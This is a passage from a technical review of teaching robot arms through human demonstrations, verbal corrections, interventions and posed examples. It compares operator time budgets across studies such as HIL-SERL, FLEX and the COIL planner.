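Each φ measures one feature of the movement, such as closeness to a laptop, and each θ is that feature's weight. After a correction, a language model can *add* a missing feature (the laptop), *generalise* it (all electronic devices) or *mask* an irrelevant one (the bowl). Demonstrations then set the weights, so FLEX can't make full use of "stay even further away from the laptop", which is about a weight rather than a feature.

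Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated robot arm, completing five rounds with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than a method that only adds features (p = 0.006) and one that only removes them (p = 0.031), but not significantly easier to use. FLEX still learned the intended reward when the researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a real arm. But no participant corrected a real robot live, and everyone worked towards a preference the researchers had set. FLEX depends on a language model's common sense, so it is less reliable for unusual personal preferences.

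### What instruction asks of the operator

A person can give commands with a microphone or keyboard, without learning to use a 3D mouse or matching a robot's posture while wearing a headset. Shi and colleagues' operators had no background in computer science or robotics research. But they had teleoperated the robot to collect its original data, so they knew what it could do. A newcomer might ask for movements the robot had never learned.

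People do much of the work before anyone gives a correction. For the bag task, Shi and colleagues collected 1,170 teleoperated recordings of 40 to 100 seconds each, or between 13 and 33 hours of motion. The operators announced each movement before making it and pressed one foot pedal for new steps and another for corrections, which let the software remove the mistakes that came before each correction. The later verbal corrections covered only about 5% as many segments as the original data. Pretrained models such as π0.7 spread the recording work over many tasks, but people still had to do it.

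Verbal correction also requires the operator to watch the robot, since they have to notice each mistake in time to speak. It can also be slower than teleoperation. In an example from Belkhale and colleagues, an operator says "move arm left" to bring an object over a bowl, but the arm overshoots. The operator then has to keep correcting a movement that would take one push of a joystick. This problem was rare on familiar tasks but more likely on new ones.

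### Plugging in a cable

Suppose a robot can grasp and move cables but has never plugged one in. The table shows what instructions a person could usefully give at each step and what those instructions leave unspecified.

| Step | Useful instruction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the right cable | "Pick up the grey cable by its plug" | A secure grasp, which the robot must already know |
| Turn the plug the right way up | "Rotate the gripper clockwise" | The last few degrees |
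| Bring it to the socket | "Move left and a bit higher" | Where exactly to stop |
| Line it up | "Back off and try again" | The final fraction of a millimetre |
| Push it in | "Push until it clicks" | How hard to push, and what to do if the plug jams |

Words are most useful in the first three steps, where the robot has to choose the right object and direction and small errors do little harm. If the robot keeps reaching for the wrong cable, one correction fixes the problem immediately, and a high-level model can learn from that correction. An operator would need much longer to teach the same choice through trial and error.

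Alignment is harder to teach with words. Verbal instructions can help with fairly close fits, such as Shi and colleagues' tape holder, which had only about 2 mm of clearance in the bag. But a connector may need finer adjustments than a person can see or describe, and the plug may have moved before the person finishes saying "a little to the left". With a 3D mouse, the operator can make the adjustment directly, and the robot can learn from it.

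Pushing a plug into its socket depends on force, which the phrases in RT-H and HiL-DAFT don't describe. Both systems derive their phrases from movement commands, so "move forward" can describe either that push or a movement through empty air. Telling the robot to "push harder" helps only if the low-level policy has learned to respond with more force.

Practice can teach a robot what instructions leave out. *ForceRFT* (2026) adds a learned correction, based partly on wrist feedback, to a VLA model's movements. When the operator takes over, the policy learns to imitate the difference between the operator's action and the model's. The critic learns only from the robot's own actions, and what the robot did before a takeover gets no credit for a success that follows. This avoids the inflated value estimates that long interventions can cause.

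If verbal instructions can get the robot through the first three steps, it needs to practise only the last two, just as Su and colleagues' robots practised only the difficult stages of longer tasks. But a coached robot would deliver the plug at a slightly different angle each time, so the practice would have to cover those angles too.

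## Choosing the mix for a task

Demonstrations, posed examples and interventions take up the operator's time in different ways. The best mix requires the least human and robot time while still producing a policy that succeeds often enough.

### Writing the budget

In minutes of the operator's time, a training run costs

cost = D + E + Q + S + R + wW + cT

- D is the time spent on demonstrations, including setup and failed attempts.
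- E is the time spent on posed examples or other example images.
- Q is the time spent labelling attempts or answering questions.
- S is the time spent on interventions, including the handover delays in the burden formula.
- R is the time spent on resets and repairs.
- W is the time spent only watching, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.
- T is the robot's time, and c is the value of a robot minute relative to a human one.

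Each minute of human time counts toward only one term, so W excludes the minutes the operator spends steering the robot or resetting the scene. The operator also sets a target success rate, because without one, not training the robot at all would take the least time. Checking the target takes time too, since a policy has to succeed in 59 trials in a row to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time.

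For the memory card, Luo and colleagues published most of the figures. The table fills in the rest with assumptions.

| Term | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Example images (E) | 5 | Published |
| Demonstrations (D) | 3.3 | 20 recordings of about 10 seconds |
| Labels (Q) | 0 | The classifier judges success |
| Interventions (S) | 8 | Assumes 15% of 53 minutes of motion |
| Resets (R) | 0 | Assumes the reset script always works |
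| Watching (W) | 82 | Assumes someone watches for the rest of the 90 minutes |

If every minute spent watching the robot counts as a full minute of work, the operator spends 98 minutes. Recording 30 demonstrations instead of 20 would add less than two minutes. The robot is busy for the same 98 minutes, so if a robot minute counts as a fifth of an operator minute, the total is equivalent to about 118 operator minutes.

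The figure for interventions is a guess, because Luo and colleagues show the intervention rate only as a curve. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the budgets of several systems and found no total for HIL-SERL's intervention time on any task. Other experiments suggest a range for it. The eight people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues controlled about 20% of 200,000 steps. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the share fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end.

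If watching counts fully as operator time, the guessed intervention rate makes no difference, because a minute of steering replaces a minute of watching. If watching doesn't count, the operator's time is 16 minutes at an intervention rate of 15%, but 37 minutes at the 54% that Deng and colleagues recorded for HIL-SERL on their own tasks. Manual resets also matter only if watching doesn't count. The card robot practised for at least 320 episodes, and resetting them by hand at five seconds each would take 27 minutes. The resets would fit into the pauses of the 90-minute session, so they would leave the 98-minute total unchanged but raise the 16 minutes to 43.

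The length of the recorded motion is a poor measure of the time people spend collecting demonstrations. When Ankile and colleagues collected 200 episodes of a robot seating a rope in two clips, they recorded 104 minutes of motion in a session of about 5.2 hours, which left about a minute of other time per episode. The time also depends on how people demonstrate the task. In *EgoAlign* (2026), a study of humanoids that carry objects from place to place, teleoperation took half an hour of setup and 130 seconds per demonstration, including the reset, so twenty demonstrations would take 73 minutes. People who did the task with their own hands needed five minutes of setup and 25 seconds per demonstration, or 13 minutes for twenty.

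### How much watching should count

The mug-pushing run that Singh and colleagues taught with posed examples also lasted 90 minutes, and their cloth-draping run took four hours. The next table gives the operator's time in minutes. The figures are based on five seconds for each of the 80 photographs and each of the 25 or 50 yes-or-no answers, with a script resetting the scene.

| Run | Hands-on time | Watching counts fully | Watching counts half | Watching is free |
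|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card, HIL-SERL | 16 | 98 | 57 | 16 |
| Mug, posed examples | 9 | 97 | 53 | 9 |
| Cloth, posed examples | 11 | 247 | 129 | 11 |

These are different tasks, and pushing a mug onto a coaster is much easier than seating a memory card, so the table compares only the operator's workload in each run. If time spent watching counts in full, the workload is almost the same for the card and mug runs and two and a half times as high for the cloth run. The cloth run has a lower workload than the card run only if watching time is weighted below about 4%.

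The mug run's advantage over the card run depends on the reset script. If a person instead put the mug back by hand after every 50 steps, the 124 resets would add about ten minutes. The mug run would still take very slightly less operator time than the card run if watching counted in full. With watching counted at half weight, the mug run would take slightly more, at 58 minutes. With watching not counted at all, it would take 19 minutes and the card run 16.

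A single weight for every run is unrealistic, though. HIL-SERL's operator has to keep a hand near the 3D mouse and can do almost nothing else, so w is close to 1. Someone who answers a question every three or four minutes can do other work in between. If they get through 30% less of that work than usual, w is 0.3. The mug run then takes 35 minutes of the operator's time and the cloth run 82, both less than the card run's 98. Posed examples save time mainly by freeing the operator between questions, and only if the robot is safe to leave alone.

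The evidence for HIL-SERL's success rate is also stronger. Its 100 successes in 100 trials rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below 97%, while Singh and colleagues tested each of their posed-example policies only ten times. Those policies would need more testing, and possibly more training, for a task with a 95% success target.

### The order of help

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of teaching a simulated drone to land on a small pad: demonstrations only, interventions only, or demonstrations for the first half of the episodes and interventions for the second. Four people each taught the drone with a joystick for 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes under each condition. The drone learned by imitation and updated its policy while the person was still teaching.

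After 20 episodes, the drone landed successfully 90% of the time when trained with both demonstrations and interventions, and 76% with demonstrations alone. After eight episodes, the success rates were 75% and 54%. Interventions alone did worst because the drone started with a random policy and took much longer to reach stable flight. Demonstrations quickly produced a stable policy but covered few of the situations that the drone's mistakes led to.

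In the 20-episode condition, the combination also used 38% fewer recorded human actions. At the drone's 10.5 actions a second, that is about 150 seconds of steering instead of 240. But people still had to watch all of every intervention episode. If watching time counts as much as steering time, most of that saving disappears, and the remaining advantage is the higher success rate for the same number of episodes.

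With four participants, the 14-point difference is only a little more than twice its standard error. Goecks and colleagues always switched from demonstrations to interventions at the halfway point, and they suggest that the best time to switch may depend on the operator. They didn't test interventions followed by demonstrations, so the experiment supports starting with demonstrations but doesn't show that people should never go back to them.

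Ankile and colleagues found that it can help to follow a correction with a full demonstration. If a robot drops an object on the way to its target, a correction shows how to pick the object up again but not how to carry it without dropping it. After such a correction, their operators returned the objects to their starting positions and demonstrated the whole task. When a robot was learning to put a pen in a holder, its success rate after one round of training was 38% with these extra demonstrations and 14% without them. After two rounds, it did about as well without them (48% and 47%), so they seem most useful early on.

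*RaC* (2025) puts more of the budget into recovery. Its operators bring the robot back to a familiar state, then complete the current part of the task, and the policy learns from both segments. Returning to a familiar state is easier to learn than making progress, and a robot that recovers well can try again several times. A long task could use both extra demonstrations to help prevent errors and recoveries to limit their consequences.

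Operators can also choose where each episode starts. Ankile and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures in a quarter of the starting arrangements. The policy must have failed 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. An operator supervising 50 episodes would therefore see about seven failures if the starts were evenly spread, and about 27 if they were all in the difficult quarter.

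The operator doesn't know in advance where the difficult quarter is. Ankile and colleagues' method finds it in rounds:

1. People record 100 demonstrations from evenly spread starting arrangements, and the computer trains a policy.
2. The robot makes 50 attempts without help.
3. The operator supervises another 50 or 100 episodes. Some begin exactly where the robot has just failed, with the failures at the earliest stage of the task first. The rest begin as far as possible from any arrangement already used.
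4. The computer retrains the policy on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

On three real tasks, final success was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than with HG-DAgger and evenly spread starts, for the same number of supervised episodes. Part of that gain came from a critic that chose among the policy's proposed actions, but changing only the starting positions also improved results in simulation. Each reset takes more work with this method because the operator has to follow a diagram to place the objects.

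If the robot practises on real jobs, the work that gets done makes up for some of the effort of supervising it. In Ankile and colleagues' study, operators and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 supervised episodes, even though many began in the most difficult arrangements.

### Whether to teach the task at all

For a job that comes up only a few times, the most efficient plan may be for the person to do it. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner that makes this decision for a whole sequence of tasks, such as sorting objects from a conveyor belt into bins. For each object, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the person to teach it one, ask which bin or grasp the person prefers, or leave the object to the person.

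Vats and colleagues assigned a cost of 10 to the robot carrying out a task, 20 to a question about a preference and 80 to the person doing the task. Teaching has a cost of 50 for an experienced teacher, 100 for an average one and 200 for a novice. A failed attempt by the robot and an object put in the wrong place each have a cost of 100.

COIL treats the plan as a *facility location* problem, like deciding where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. The tasks are the customers, and each way of getting a task done is a possible warehouse. The planner minimises

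Σ cost of each option opened + Σ cost of serving each task from its cheapest open option

Asking the person to do a task has a fixed cost of 80 and covers only that task. Teaching has a fixed cost of 50 to 200, but then covers similar later tasks at 10 each, plus the expected cost of failures. The planner repeatedly chooses the option with the lowest cost per task. For three identical bottles and an average teacher, teaching has a cost of (100 + 3 × 10) / 3, or about 43 per bottle, compared with 80 for asking the person to do it.

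To decide whether to ask about a preference, COIL finds the lowest-cost plan for each possible answer and averages their costs, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks only if this average plus 20 is no higher than the cost of the current plan. It replans after every action, and if a lesson fails, it lowers its estimate of the next one's chance of success.

These costs determine how often a task must recur before teaching pays. For n identical tasks with one question about preferences, and no failures, teaching is cheaper when

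n > (teaching cost + 20) / 70

The table applies this to a simulated grid world with 15 objects of up to nine kinds. If the person did everything, the cost would be 1,200.

| Teaching cost | Repetitions at which teaching breaks even | Tasks COIL left to the person | COIL's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.4 of 15 | 631 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.8 of 15 | 840 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 13.2 of 15 | 1,158 |

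With an experienced teacher, teaching the robot to handle a single object has exactly the same cost as handling it by hand, so all four planners in the comparison had the same average cost. With a novice, COIL assigned almost everything to the person and reduced the cost by only 3.5% compared with not using the robot. Careful planning matters most with an average teacher. There, COIL's cost was 6% lower than that of the best alternative, mainly because it didn't ask about preferences for objects that the person would handle anyway.

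In a second simulation, an arm packed 30 objects, including mugs too wide for its gripper. COIL's costs were 11–17% lower than those of the best competing planner. After a failed lesson, COIL left the mugs to the person. When teaching had a high cost, COIL's total cost averaged 2,099, compared with 2,400 for a person working alone. A competing planner that kept requesting lessons averaged 2,644, more than the person working alone.

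On a real conveyor with 20 objects per run, Vats and colleagues lowered the cost of doing a task by hand to 50, so sorting everything by hand would have cost 1,000. Over four runs, COIL averaged 870 and the competing method 1,075. In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn to pick up a shiny white mug, and COIL's cost rose to 1,280. Even a good planner can therefore lose time on a short job if the robot doesn't learn what it is taught.

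No one measured how much effort these lessons would take. Vats and colleagues assigned the effort values, and a previously trained policy supplied the demonstrations on the conveyor. COIL also has to know the list of tasks in advance and predict which tasks a new skill will cover. Its effort values suit skills a robot can learn from a quick lesson, since teaching in the simulations takes at most two and a half times as much effort as doing the task once. The memory card takes much longer to teach, so its break-even point is in the hundreds of insertions.

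### Matching the help to the task

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) observe that the right kind of help depends on the task, the user and what the robot has already learned. The budget allows more specific guidance.

Corrections are well suited to tasks with tight fits. In *BEE* (2026), operators took over whenever the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from, and most of their corrections came during the contact phase, where precision is critical. Extra demonstrations mostly repeat the easy approach to the slot, which may be why they couldn't replace corrections for inserting the memory card.

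The range of starting positions matters as much as the fit. Luo and colleagues' memory-card robot started within a 4 cm range and with up to six degrees of rotation, so the 98-minute figure applies only to those conditions. In Ankile and colleagues' simulations, HIL-SERL learned to put a square nut on a peg with 94% success when the nut started within an area of 0.5 by 11.5 cm and the peg stayed still. Success fell to 2% when the nut started within an area of 23 by 51 cm and the peg moved too. For a wide range, the operator should give more demonstrations, spread them evenly and then concentrate on the cases where the robot fails. In a factory, a simple fixture that holds the part in the same place may save more time than any change to the teaching.

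Very fast movements, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, leave no time for a correction, so watching for a chance to intervene would waste the operator's effort. The operator's main work in such a task is likely to be resetting the scene between attempts, so automating the reset should come first.

How much an operator needs to watch a task depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If a mistake can break something, the budget should also include the probability of damage multiplied by its cost. At $20 an hour, the 82 minutes spent watching the memory-card robot would cost about $27. If unattended practice could break a $150 motherboard, watching is worth its cost when it lowers the chance of that by more than 18 percentage points. Using a cheap practice board would strengthen the case for leaving the robot unattended.

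Posed examples work best when a picture shows whether the task is done, as with a mug on a coaster. If success depends on something the camera can't see, such as how hard the robot pressed, the operator needs to add a force sensor, label attempts or demonstrate the method. Labelling should continue only while the expected value of another question exceeds the effort of answering it, a rule given in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). The paper also warns that the most informative question in theory may offer two choices that a person can't tell apart, so a slightly less informative question that people can answer reliably may be better.

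Extra robots reduce the operator time needed per robot. A finished policy can run on many identical machines, so the 98 minutes come to about five per robot if there are 20, which makes a long, careful teaching session easier to justify. One person can also supervise several robots while they learn, but only if the robots can wait safely and the alarms are reliable.

A novice should spend less of the available effort on steering. Hand guidance, posed examples and yes-or-no questions take less skill than steering with a 3D mouse. With COIL's costs, a novice should teach only tasks that recur at least four times. If a novice must steer, RL is usually a safer choice than imitation. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the actions people took when they intervened were worth no more than those the finished policy would have chosen in the same states, and a method that copied the interventions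 would keep the inferior actions. The method in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* uses interventions to adjust the critic instead of copying them, so it can tolerate moderately clumsy steering. But the same trained operator supervised every run, so it is still unknown how clumsy a beginner's steering can be before such a method fails.
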